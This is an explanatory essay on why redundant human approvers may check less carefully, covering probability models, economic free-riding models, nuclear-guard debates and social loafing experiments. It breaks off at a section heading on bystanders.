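# Declining diligence among redundant human approvers

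## Why a second approval is expected to multiply protection

Many organisations let a risky action go ahead only after two or more people have approved it, expecting one to catch what another misses. Citigroup had such an arrangement in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of the intended $280. A payments employee missed the error, and so did a second official who, according to Fortune (2025), was assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it at the start of the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry posted, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later.

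No money left Citigroup, and the bank told Lake that other controls would have stopped any from leaving (*Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, 2025). Anna Kooi, who advises banks, told Lake that gaps in training, alert thresholds or complacency might explain why two people let the figure through. The facts fit any of these explanations, but complacent checkers may hardly look, while badly trained ones may look hard and still miss the problem.

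An approver is a person who must agree before an action can go ahead. In redundant approval, several approvers check the same thing, although one competent check could catch the error. If one approver checks the price and another the legal terms, their approvals are not redundant, because neither checks the other's part. Under a unanimity rule, the action proceeds only if every approver agrees, so a single objection blocks it. The miss probability is the chance that a check lets an error through.

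Approvers may check at the same time (parallel checking) or one after another (sequential checking). *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) illustrates parallel checking with crew members who together watch a ship's or an aircraft's autopilot, and sequential checking with two radiologists who read the same mammogram in turn. In a blinded check, the later person does not see the earlier person's verdict. Citigroup's check was sequential and presumably not blinded, since the second official would have known that a colleague had already let the payment pass.

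Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. There are two possible reasons for it. In diffusion of responsibility, people feel less personal duty to act when others could act instead. In free-riding, people calculate that they can do less because others' effort already lowers the risk.

### The product rule

Suppose that one approver misses a given error with probability m. A second approver checks just as carefully, and this person's lapses have nothing to do with the first person's. Of the errors that slip past the first approver, the second will again miss a fraction m, so both miss with probability m × m. A third lets through a fraction m of what remains. In general n approvers all miss the error with probability

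m^n

and this is the product rule. With m = 0.1, one error in 10 gets past a single approver, 1 in 100 gets past two and 1 in 1,000 gets past three. Approvers of unequal skill fit the same scheme: miss probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 multiply to 0.03. Cymek works the rule through for detection instead of misses. A person who finds 70% of suspect components forms, with an equally able and wholly independent colleague, a pair that finds 91%, and a third such person would bring the figure to 97.3%.

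The idea came from engineering. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the result that most of them gave. The whole could then be more reliable than any of its parts. Downer stresses that engineers also came to value redundancy because multiplying failure probabilities let them put a number on reliability they had no practical way of testing. If a part fails with probability 0.0001 over some period, two independent parts in parallel both fail with probability 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 0.00000001. Engineers can calculate this without running the hundred million or so trials it would take to see one such failure.

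In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau extended the argument from vacuum tubes to government offices, opposing administrators who saw any overlap between offices as waste. He put the product rule into words, holding that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" would yield "geometric increases in reliability" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022).

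Rules that require two people are now common, though not all rest on this argument. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, follows the four-eyes principle, under which at least two people must approve a decision or transaction. Banks apply the principle to lending. The Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* gives the example of a credit decision that a second, independent person must review and sign. For nuclear weapons, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is meant to prevent a lone individual from performing "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", and the Air Force requires each member of the pair to be able to detect such an act promptly. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* is narrower, requiring only that no lone individual have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive.

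Two-person rules therefore guard against both deliberate wrongdoing and honest mistakes. To stop a thief or saboteur, the second person mostly needs to be present and unwilling to collude. The second person can catch an honest mistake only by checking the work, and this is the case in which organisations rely on the product rule.

### The price of unanimity

Approvers also make the opposite mistake and object to an action that has nothing wrong with it. Let each approver wrongly block a sound action with probability f. The action goes ahead only if all n approvers clear it, which happens with probability (1 − f)^n when their objections are independent, so the group blocks it with probability

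1 − (1 − f)^n.

For small f this is close to n × f. Missed errors shrink by multiplication, then, while false blocks pile up roughly by addition. With m = 0.1 and, for illustration, f = 0.05, the figures are:

| Approvers | Chance that all miss a real error | Chance that at least one blocks a sound action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 22.6% |

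Whether another approver is worth adding depends heavily on prevalence, the share of checked items that contain an error. If 10 of 10,000 actions contain an error, a single approver misses one of the ten on average and blocks about 500 sound actions. A second approver stops another 0.9 errors on average and blocks about 475 more sound actions. A third stops another 0.09 errors and blocks about 450 more. That may be worthwhile for work on a nuclear weapon, but it would be hard to defend for routine payments unless someone can clear up a false objection quickly and easily.

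Cymek's laboratory experiments show the same trade-off with real people. Participants searched images for rare targets. Pairs whose second member could not see the first one's marks found more targets than people working alone, but they also raised more false alarms.

Von Neumann's machines avoided the problem by using majority votes. With the same values of m and f, a majority vote of three approvers lets through 2.8% of errors and blocks 0.7% of sound actions, both lower than the rates for a single approver. Requiring unanimity lets even fewer errors through but blocks more sound actions than a single approver would. This tradeoff makes sense where a wrongly approved action does far more harm than a delayed one.

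Frequent false blocks may also make approvers less careful. Norman (2004) argues in *With safety and security, more can be less* that when safety requirements get in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers defeat them, for example by propping locked doors open with waste baskets. An approver who tires of holding up sound actions and starts approving doubtful ones will lower f, but only by raising m.

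### Two assumptions

The product rule holds only if each person checks as carefully as they would alone, so that m stays the same when a colleague joins. The misses must also be independent, meaning that the next approver is no more likely to miss an error that one approver has already missed than to miss any other error.

People who check carefully when alone may become more or less careful when others are also checking. Cymek cites research in which the mere presence of others raised effort on simple, well-practised tasks, and in which people worked harder to make up for a weak colleague. The worry about redundant approval is that effort will fall. Cheng (2005) points out in *Redundancy and Reliability* that reliability depends on both the number of checkers and each one's probability of missing an error, and that adding checkers often raises that probability because each person can rely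 on the others.

If reduced effort raises each approver's miss probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the two together miss 4% of errors. At the original rate, the product rule predicts that the pair would miss 1%, and one person working alone would miss 10%. The second approver stops adding protection only when each person's miss probability reaches about 0.32, the square root of 0.1.

Approvers can fail to be independent even when they are all trying their hardest. Downer gives the engineering example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its maiden flight in 1996. Its guidance computer produced a number too large for the system to handle and shut down, passing control to a backup. The identical backup reached the same result and shut down a few milliseconds later. Two approvers with the same training, reading the same misleading summary, can fail together in much the same way. Paté‐Cornell,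 Dillon and Guikema (2004) write that independence between redundant components "is rarely the case", but that a second component generally lowers the chance of failure.

Nuclear risk analysts met this difficulty when they multiplied failure probabilities for control-room staff. WASH-1400, a US study of reactor safety from the 1970s, gave each operator a 0.1 chance of failing at certain tasks half an hour after a major loss of coolant. It assumed three qualified operators and put their joint chance of failure at 1 in 1,000. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann reviewed the figure in a 1980 draft handbook for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, and thought it might have been too optimistic. For one step, acting within two minutes of an alarm, they kept the 0.1 for each operator but no longer assumed independence, and got about 1 in 100, ten times the estimate under independence. Both numbers are expert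 judgments, because there were no hard data, and the change hardly affected the study's overall result. Under later NRC guidance, analysts assume at least moderate, and then high, dependence for successive checkers who look over an operator's shoulder.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) treats people's awareness of one another as a breach of independence. It is clearer to treat effort and independence separately. If two approvers both skim because the other is there, their misses may still be independent, but each misses more errors, so m is higher. Approvers who both read every line can still miss the same error because the same line misleads them both. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), an article on whether extra guards make nuclear sites safer, also lists shirking and common failures as separate problems.

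Nobody can tell from a pair's results alone which assumption has failed. Suppose that a bank plants errors in its payments and finds that pairs of approvers, each of whom misses 10% when working alone, together miss 5% rather than the 1% expected from the product rule. Perhaps both have eased off, and each now misses about 22%, independently of the other (0.22 × 0.22 is roughly 0.05). Or perhaps each still misses 10%, but half of the errors that one misses are also missed by the other (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). In the first case, the bank could make each approver answerable for individual results. In the second, that would do little, and it would be better to give the approvers different information to check against. For example, the employee who finally caught Citigroup's $81 trillion error had noticed a problem in the account balances.

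Norman's main example has the same ambiguity. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason. The product rule did not hold. Even if each of 100 reviewers had a 90% chance of missing the error, the rule would put the chance of all of them missing it at about 1 in 38,000. But diligent reviewers would also have missed the error together if they worked from the same faulty drawing, and many of the reviewers may not have been asked to check the switches.

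Separate records of each approver's verdict would show whether individual miss probabilities had risen. But they would not distinguish a second approver who didn't look from one who looked thoroughly, noticed something odd and deferred to the colleague who had already signed. To identify social loafing, researchers have to measure effort directly. Cymek and colleagues criticize an earlier experiment, in which pairs watching an automated system did no better than individuals, because the experimenters had not recorded how much anyone monitored. In their own study, participants could verify the automation's diagnosis only by clicking to open the underlying readings, and the computer logged every click. Cymek's later image-search experiments timed each inspection and measured how much of the image the participant had covered. Experimenters can use such measures to compare a person's effort in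 a pair with the effort of someone working alone, regardless of what either of them found.

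## How knowing that others will check changes the effort worth making

An approver can free-ride without being lazy or badly trained. A careful check takes time and attention, and it makes a difference only if the item contains an error that nobody else would have stopped. Economists have worked out how far an approver who weighs that effort against the benefit would ease off when a colleague is also checking. Depending on how much effort a careful check takes, adding a second approver may increase the organisation's protection, leave it unchanged, or reduce it.

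### Shared penalties and private effort

Cheng considers a team of n people watching the same system for errors. If an error gets past everyone, each member receives the full penalty B rather than a share of it. Being careful takes effort, which each member bears alone. Not looking takes no effort, each further cut in a person's miss probability takes more effort than the last, and catching every error would take infinite effort.

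Let A be the expected penalty if nobody looks, which is B times the chance that there is an error to find. Suppose that each of a member's n − 1 colleagues has miss probability m. The member then chooses a miss probability x that makes

A × m^(n−1) × x + C(x)

as small as possible, where C(x) is the cost of getting down to x. Colleagues let through only a fraction m^(n−1) of errors, and the member's care matters only for those. It is worth taking more care until the next small cut in x costs as much as it saves. Cheng shows that there is one equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone) where all members are equally careful. In it,

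A × m^(n−1) = marginal cost of lowering m.

For a lone approver, the left side is A. Adding a colleague who misses one error in ten reduces it to a tenth of A, so the lone approver's old level of care is no longer worth the effort. Both people become less careful. As they do, each misses more errors that the other could catch, which makes care more valuable again and stops the decline. Cheng proves that each member's miss probability always rises with n.

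The team may still improve, since more people are looking. Multiplying both sides of the condition by m turns the left side into A × m^n, the expected penalty that remains after everyone has checked. The right side becomes m times the marginal cost, which is proportional to the effort needed to cut one's own misses by 1%. If that effort falls as people ease off, the remaining loss shrinks with each new member. Cheng states this requirement as an elasticity. When m rises by 1%, the marginal cost must fall by more than 1%. If it falls by less, the larger team lets more errors through than the smaller one.

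Suppose each unit of effort catches the same proportion of the remaining errors. An approver who makes effort e then misses an error with probability exp(−e), which is 37% after one unit, 14% after two and 5% after three. Multiplying the approvers' miss probabilities adds their efforts in the exponent, so the team's miss probability depends only on its total effort.

If every unit of effort costs the same amount k, approvers stop when A × exp(−total effort) has fallen to k. That gives

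total effort = ln(A/k),

and the number of approvers does not come into it. Two approvers split the effort that one would have made alone, and in every case the team misses a fraction k/A of errors. If A is 100 times k, a lone approver misses 1%. Two approvers miss 10% each, and together they also miss 1%. An auditor who measured the two at work would find that the product rule held, since 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01. It would have failed as a forecast, though, because anyone who started from the lone approver's 1% would have expected the pair to miss only 0.01%.

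Attention often becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. To capture this, let effort cost (k/2)e², so that each unit costs more than the one before. Each of n approvers now stops when

k × e = A × exp(−n × e).

The table gives the numerical solutions for both kinds of cost, again with A/k = 100.

| Approvers | Constant cost: each misses | Constant cost: all miss | Rising cost: each misses | Rising cost: all miss |
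|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 14% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 22% | 1% | 24% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 40% | 1% | 39% | 0.9% |

When each extra bit of effort is harder than the last, the second approver does help, cutting the errors that get through by about two-fifths. But the product rule, applied to the lone approver's 3.4%, predicts that two people will miss 0.11%, and they miss about 17 times that. Together they put in only 16% more effort than the lone approver. The total burden of that effort is a third lower, because two people working moderately hard suffer less than one working to exhaustion. Much of the benefit of the second approver therefore goes to the approvers themselves, as easier work.

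Both cases keep Cheng's assumption that each approver bears the full penalty. If the approvers instead divide a fixed penalty equally, each has less at stake as the team grows. Two approvers with constant costs then miss 2% of errors, and three miss 3%. With rising costs, the team misses 3.4% whatever its size, so dividing the penalty cancels the whole gain from adding approvers.

Gerardi and Yariv, cited in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025), similarly found that the best size for a committee depends on the cost and precision of its members' information.

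### The volunteer's dilemma

In some approvals, the only choice is between reading the document and signing it unread. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses situations of this kind, in which one volunteer is enough to protect everybody. Suppose an approver who reads loses c in effort, and a single reader always finds the error. If nobody reads, each approver loses b on average, where b is larger than c.

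A lone approver reads, because reading costs less than the expected loss. With several approvers, no choice is best regardless of what the others do. Reading is wasted if a colleague reads as well, and skipping is expensive if nobody does. In the symmetric equilibrium, each approver skips with the same probability s, set so that reading and skipping cost the same on average. Reading always costs c. Skipping costs b, but only when all n − 1 colleagues skip too, so

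c = b × s^(n−1).

This gives s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that all n skip is s^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

With c/b = 0.1, a lone approver reads every item. Two approvers each skip 10% of items, and no one reads 1% of them. Three approvers each skip 32%, and no one reads 3.2%. The unread share rises to 5.6% with five approvers and approaches 10% as the group grows.

The approvers themselves gain nothing from being able to leave the work to a colleague, because each still loses c on average, exactly as much as by reading every item. Diekmann made this point about the game in general and linked its frequent bad outcomes to diffusion of responsibility.

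The result fits on the same scale as Cheng's, the elasticity of the marginal cost of lowering one's miss probability. Here that elasticity is zero, because each extra reading has the same cost c however often the approver already reads. Extra approvers do harm at an elasticity of zero and change nothing at an elasticity of 1, as in the constant-cost case above.

Naming one responsible reader removes the problem. The game has other equilibria, in which one person always reads and everybody else always skips. The reader has no reason to stop, knowing that nobody else will read the item and that b is larger than c. The others avoid c at no risk. The approvers lack a way to settle who reads, but an organisation can choose the reader in advance, without fines or inspections. The approvers can also settle it by talking. Diekmann concluded that there is a definite answer to which strategy is rational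 only when the players can communicate freely.

Goodwill among colleagues may not be enough to keep a larger group of approvers diligent. According to *The volunteers dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, larger groups are still less likely than smaller ones to produce the shared benefit, even when their members are close relatives.

Relying on one named reader does give up any protection from a second. If the named reader finds only nine errors in ten, a second reading saves each approver 0.1 × b, which at c/b = 0.1 only equals the effort of reading, c. The organisation may still want the second reading because it may stand to lose far more than any approver does. It would then have to assign that reading to a named person too.

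Laboratory tests support only half of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, had people play the game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often, when the theory predicted more often. The researchers could explain this by allowing for some randomness in people's choices. If each person in a group of n volunteers at least one time in five, the chance that nobody does is at most 0.8^n, which shrinks as the group grows.

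Other experiments have had similar results. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that the evidence confirms that individuals contribute less in larger groups, but typically fails to show that the groups do worse. In the paper's model, the chance of success rises gradually with effort, and a larger group can do better or worse depending on the shape of the curve relating the two. So the fall in individual effort is much better established than the paradox that three approvers protect less well than one.

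### Approvers with unequal stakes

Approvers rarely have the same amount to lose or find checking equally easy. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian studied how such differences matter when reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts and each unit of effort is as burdensome as the last. For identical people he finds, as above, that total effort stays the same as the group grows, but the total that would be best for the group rises because a failure hurts more people.

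Free-riding becomes extreme when approvers have unequal stakes. Suppose the expected loss is 100 times the cost of a unit of effort for one approver and 50 times for the other. The approver with more at stake checks until only 1% of errors get through. Further effort would then save the other approver only half of what it cost, so the other does nothing. The work may also fall to the wrong person. A manager who answers for a payment may end up reading everything while a clerk who could do it faster signs without reading.

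A larger group also has one advantage when checking is easier for some people than for others. It is more likely to include someone who finds it easy, and if everyone has the same stake in the outcome, that person determines how reliable the whole group is.

Varian's remedy is to fine the person who can prevent failure at the lowest cost. The fine equals the losses that a failure causes everyone else. With two approvers who each stand to lose 100 times the cost of a unit of effort, the fine doubles one approver's stake and cuts the errors that get through from 1% to 0.5%. The other approver can still do nothing. Like naming a reader, the fine makes one person responsible, and it also makes that person account for losses to others that they would otherwise ignore.

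Varian also shows that if the second approver can see how much effort the first has made, reliability is never higher than when both choose their effort at once, and may be lower. Suppose the approver with the larger stake goes first. If this approver does nothing, the colleague will check until 2% of errors get through. The first approver prefers that outcome to making the effort needed to reach 1%. If the approver with the smaller stake goes first, the miss probability stays at 1%, so Varian recommends this order. In practice, the second approver usually sees only a signature and has to guess how much effort the first one made.

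In Varian's analysis, free-riding disappears when reliability depends on whoever tries least, because nobody can make up for a colleague's neglect. Approvals come close to this case when they are not redundant, as when one person approves the price and another approves the legal terms.

Makino, Akai and colleagues (2021) compared the two arrangements in an experiment with 72 students at Niigata University in Japan, described in *Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability on system*. They based the experiment on a model from Hausken's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory* (2002), which treats reliability as a public good that people pay for privately. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and could spend some on maintaining a machine. Two students' machines formed a system, and both students earned another 25 tokens if it kept running.

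When either machine could keep the system going, students who knew the odds spent an average of 2.45 tokens each, and the system's reliability averaged 0.78. When both machines had to work, the students spent an average of 4.78 each, but reliability was only 0.49. Giving each student sole charge of a necessary machine nearly doubled individual effort, but that didn't make up for the loss of a backup.

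Under the experiment's payoff rules, a person alone with one machine would earn the most by spending 6 tokens, which gives a reliability of 0.90. No student played alone, but the pairs with a backup spent less than 6 tokens between them and got a less reliable system. Students who needed both machines also spent less than 6 tokens, the best reply to a partner who spent 6, so free-riding may not explain the whole shortfall.

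### Adding guards at nuclear sites

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the U.S. Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure. One of his reasons was what he called social shirking. Downer explains that this happens when each person who shares a task believes the others will do whatever is left undone.

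Sagan later gave an example in *On the Brink*, in The American Scholar. In August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under its wings, while its pilots thought the weapons were conventional. Sagan writes that nobody had double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed somebody else would.

Wrong beliefs about how careful a colleague is can remove all protection. If each of the two approvers with constant costs believes the other is still as careful as a lone approver, who misses 1%, neither gains by making any effort, and both sign without reading. This is worse than any outcome in Cheng's model, where members reduce their effort but judge correctly how careful their colleagues are.

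Sagan's other behavioural reason was overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take greater risks. *With safety and security, more can be less* gives the example of a machine with a second limit detector, whose operators become willing to run past the first limit because they expect the backup to catch any problem. Downer suggests that something similar contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA had long known of trouble with the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but was reassured that each had a second one behind it.

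Where several people approve an action, the person who prepares it may be the most likely to relax by more than the extra checking makes up for. In the rising-cost case, adding a second approver cut the team's chance of missing an error from 3.4% to 2.0%. If staff grew careless and submitted 1.7 times as many errors, as many would get through as with one approver, unless the approvers noticed and checked harder.

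Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance but objected that Sagan's conclusion depended on the curve he had assumed. Sagan's illustration starts with a guard who is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. With six guards nobody is effective at all. Bunn replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness to 85%, or in a milder version 95%, of what it was. Working the curves through gives these chances that at least one guard succeeds:

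| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | No shirking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 94% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, so the people who run them evidently don't believe that effectiveness collapses beyond a handful. This is weak evidence, since Sagan's complaint was that such people overlook the problem. Bunn's stronger point was that nobody had published data on how effectiveness actually changes with the number of guards. He proposed collecting some from exercises with mock attackers, but warned that guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual.

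Organisations that use redundant approval usually ask for two or three signatures, and the curves differ much less over that range than at six. A second guard helps even under Sagan's assumption, but this depends on starting from a mediocre guard. If one guard alone is 75% effective, each of two can drop to 50% before the pair is no better than one. When approvers are very careful, a modest amount of shirking can undo the benefit of adding a second. If one approver alone catches 99% of errors, two have only to drop to 90% each for the second to add nothing. If Bunn's factor of 0.85 applied to them, each would catch about 84%, and the pair would miss 2.5% of errors, compared with 1% for one person alone.

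Bunn also gave reasons why guards might do better in numbers. Some guards at U.S. nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. Approvers have no obvious equivalent, though they may find it easier to object to a powerful colleague's plan when someone else backs them.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's reasons in a computer simulation. Simulated administrators hire guards whenever they perceive a gap in security, which they do after a delay. Ten fully effective guards are enough to close the gap. To represent shirking, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that effectiveness falls to 0.7 once there are 20% more guards than normally needed, to 0.6 at 50% more, and to 0.55 at double the number or more.

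Shirking alone wasted guards but did not stop the administrators from reaching the security they wanted. Overcompensation alone, in which they opened more risky facilities whenever security looked good, did not make the system backfire either. Security fell when terrorists could infiltrate the guard force, and shirking made the fall worse.

The finding that shirking is harmless follows largely from the simulation's assumptions. Guards add their strengths together, and each always keeps at least 55% of full effectiveness, so enough hiring must eventually make up for any shirking. Even so, on the assumed figures, 12 guards do the work of 8.4 and 15 do the work of 9. A site with 10 attentive guards would have to expand to more than 17 before it was any stronger. Administrators who did not know about shirking would see the shortfall as a reason to hire still more, much as an organisation may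 respond to a missed error by requiring another signature.

### Professional approvers

In all these incentive models, approvers suffer only when an error gets past everyone. Many workplaces operate this way, because nobody looks into an error that a colleague has stopped. But under a unanimity rule, an organisation can easily tell who missed an error when one approver signs and another raises an objection that proves right. If it holds the person who signed to account as it would after a real loss, the factor m^(n−1) drops out of Cheng's condition, and each approver has as much reason to be careful as when working alone. The incentive to free-ride comes from penalising only joint failures, which an organisation can change without removing any approvers.

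Few approvers will calculate an equilibrium, but they may reach one through experience. In the Japanese experiment, students with a backup machine began without knowing how spending affected reliability. They cut their spending over 30 rounds and averaged 2.59 tokens in the last ten, close to the 2.45 they spent once they knew the odds. They learned from seeing accidents and what their partners spent. An approver of rare, high-stakes actions may go years without either kind of feedback, and could settle on far too little effort or keep up more than self-interest would justify.

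How quickly the effort of checking rises with thoroughness probably depends on the kind of check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts containing planted errors, and nine lookups were enough to cover every line. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each lookup after the first added eight or nine percentage points, which is close to the constant marginal effort in the volunteer's dilemma, although the exact shape is uncertain with 25 drafts at each level. A person working down a checklist may face a similar curve, and so be strongly tempted to leave lines to a colleague. Someone looking for subtle flaws in a plan is more likely to find that each further improvement takes more effort than the last, and in that case a second approver adds more.

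A heavy workload can lead approvers not to look at all. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who review AI drafts. In its model, the best amount of effort is zero whenever the perceived risk of an error is below some threshold, and a longer queue raises that threshold. Requiring a second signature can discourage careful checking in two ways. Each approver perceives less risk because somebody else is looking too, and if the organisation hires nobody new, each person has twice as many items to read. Bunn made a similar point about guard forces that grow by making the same people work longer hours.

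Professional pride is the main thing missing from these calculations. *With safety and security, more can be less* maintains that even the best and most motivated professionals shirk when others check, but gives no measurements. *Secret ballots and costly information gathering* includes professional norms in a game-theoretic model of jurors who choose whether to pay attention. Where inattention makes a wrong verdict more likely than not, the jurors may settle into either high or low attention. If they look down on shirking, they settle into high attention, and a smaller jury decides better. If they tolerate it, attention is low and adding jurors helps, up to a limit. The result may not carry over exactly to approvers, because a single approver can block an action, whereas jurors vote. If it does, an organisation whose staff would be ashamed to sign something unread has the least to gain from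 adding another approver.

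## Social loafing and diffusion of responsibility in experiments

Approvers in the incentive models reduce their effort after weighing it against the benefit. Psychologists have seen people in groups reduce their effort even with almost nothing to weigh, in experiments that asked students only to make as much noise as they could. Later experimenters found what makes the drop larger or smaller, and a few tested pairs of people who checked the same thing at the same time.

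### Shouting alone and in groups

The research goes back to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who had people pull on a rope alone and in groups. Schimmel and Daniel, in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, date his experiment to 1913. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, report that one person pulled with an average force of 63 kg, three people with 160 kg and eight with 248 kg, which is less than half of eight times the individual average. Ringelmann blamed poor coordination, since people in a group do not all pull at the same moment. Two approvers reading the same document do not need to synchronise their efforts, so his result matters for them only if people in groups also try less hard.

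In 1974, Alan Ingham and three colleagues tested whether people pull less hard on a rope when they think others are pulling too. They blindfolded participants and let them believe they had partners when they were actually pulling alone. Participants pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they believed they had one partner, and at 85% when they believed they had two to six. Latané and colleagues found this convincing but saw another possible explanation. Everyone who was not pulling stood and watched, so participants who knew they were pulling alone also had the largest audience and may have been trying to impress it.

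Their own experiments tested shouting and clapping instead of rope-pulling. In the first, eight groups of six male students at Ohio State University shouted or clapped as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time, alone and in twos, fours and sixes. Each person's share of the sound pressure fell to 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in fours and 40% in sixes. Some of this loss was physical, because sound waves partly cancel each other and people do not reach their loudest at the same instant.

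To separate the two causes, Latané and colleagues put blindfolds and headphones on another 36 students. The headphones played a loud recording of six people shouting, so nobody could hear himself or anyone else. On some trials, the experimenters told one student that he was shouting with one other person, or with all five, and told everyone else to keep quiet. Only one person made noise in these pseudo-groups, so coordination could not fail, and the audience stayed the same size throughout. Any drop in volume therefore had to come from the student trying less hard.

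| Size of group | Real group, sound per person | Pseudo-group, sound per person | Loss from lower effort | Loss from poor coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| 2 | 66% | 82% | 18 points | 16 points |
| 6 | 36% | 74% | 26 points | 38 points |

Latané and colleagues attributed about half the loss to lower effort, which is right for pairs but too high for groups of six, where the share is nearer two-fifths. Most of the drop in effort came with the first partner, and four more partners reduced it by only another eight percentage points. If approvers behaved the same way, adding a second approver would reduce each person's care more than adding a third or fourth.

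Because the students shouted both alone and in groups, they might have saved their voices for the turns when the experimenters could tell who was shouting, as Latané and colleagues recognised. If so, the figures exaggerate how much less the students would have tried if they had only ever shouted in groups. But many approvers face the same choice, because they have other work for which they alone are responsible and can save their attention for it.

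Latané and colleagues offered three explanations for the drop. People may aim only to make enough noise, which takes less effort when others are helping, although these students had repeatedly promised to shout as loudly as they could. They may expect only a share of the credit for the group's result, so extra effort brings each of them less. Or they may arrive expecting others to slack and see no reason to work hard for them.

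The last explanation and the incentive models make opposite predictions about how an approver responds to a careless colleague. In Cheng's model, an approver's care becomes more valuable when a colleague misses more errors, so the approver should work harder. Under the last explanation, approvers would work less because they resent carrying a shirker. Telling approvers how often second checkers sign without reading might therefore make them more careful or less, depending on which motive is stronger.

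Shouting is also a simpler task than checking. Every shout adds to the total, whereas one thorough check can make another unnecessary, which should make checkers more willing to leave the work to someone else. On the other hand, checkers might take more care because a missed error may do far more harm than a quiet shout. Latané and colleagues cite one study of mental work, in which people who shared the job of evaluating poems and editorials with other anonymous evaluators reported less mental effort than those with sole responsibility. This task is closer to reading a document for approval, but the finding relies on self-reports.

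### What makes loafing stronger or weaker

Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled 78 studies of social loafing in a 1993 meta-analysis. On average, people working together put in 0.44 standard deviations less effort than people working alone, a moderate effect. If effort follows a bell curve, the typical group member tried less hard than about two-thirds of the people who worked alone.

The size of the effect depended especially on whether anyone could evaluate individual output, how well people expected their co-workers to perform, how meaningful the task was, and the participants' culture. Schimmel and Daniel cite a 1989 comparison of the United States and China in which people from collectivist cultures loafed less. Cymek, reviewing the wider research, adds that people loaf more when their contributions duplicate one another and when the task is easy.

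A second approver of routine payments meets most of these conditions. The work is dull, a trusted colleague checks the same document, and nobody measures how carefully either of them reads.

Karau and Williams explained the pattern with their Collective Effort Model. In this model, people try hard if they expect effort to improve their performance, expect that performance to bring about some outcome, and value the outcome. The model multiplies these three factors, so effort falls to almost nothing if any one of them is close to zero. Working in a group mostly weakens the link between performance and outcome, because a person's work must then change the group's result, that result must change what the group receives, and some of what the group receives must reach that person.

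As in Cheng's model, an approver's careful reading does not change the group's result if a colleague would have caught the error anyway. But the psychological model covers more of what people value, including praise, embarrassment and satisfaction as well as penalties, so it predicts that people may work harder merely because somebody will tell them how well they did.

Williams, Harkins and Latané tested part of this prediction in 1981 by again having students shout. The students shouted as hard in groups as alone when they believed that the experimenters could always measure their individual output, but made less effort even when alone if they believed that nobody could ever measure it. Their beliefs about being measured evidently mattered more than whether they were in a group.

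A signature records who approved a document, but not how carefully they checked it. Harkins and Jackson found in 1985 that identifying each person's output removed loafing only if people also thought others could compare it with their co-workers' output. Two signatures on the same form don't show whether one approver spent a minute on the document and the other an hour. The approvers' work can be compared when an error comes to light, or when one approver objects and the other does not.

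People also loaf less when their contributions are distinct, because believing that their work is not a duplicate gives them a reason to do it well. Giving approvers different records to check against makes them less likely to miss the same errors, and it should also make them more careful.

### Bystanders and the chance that somebody acts

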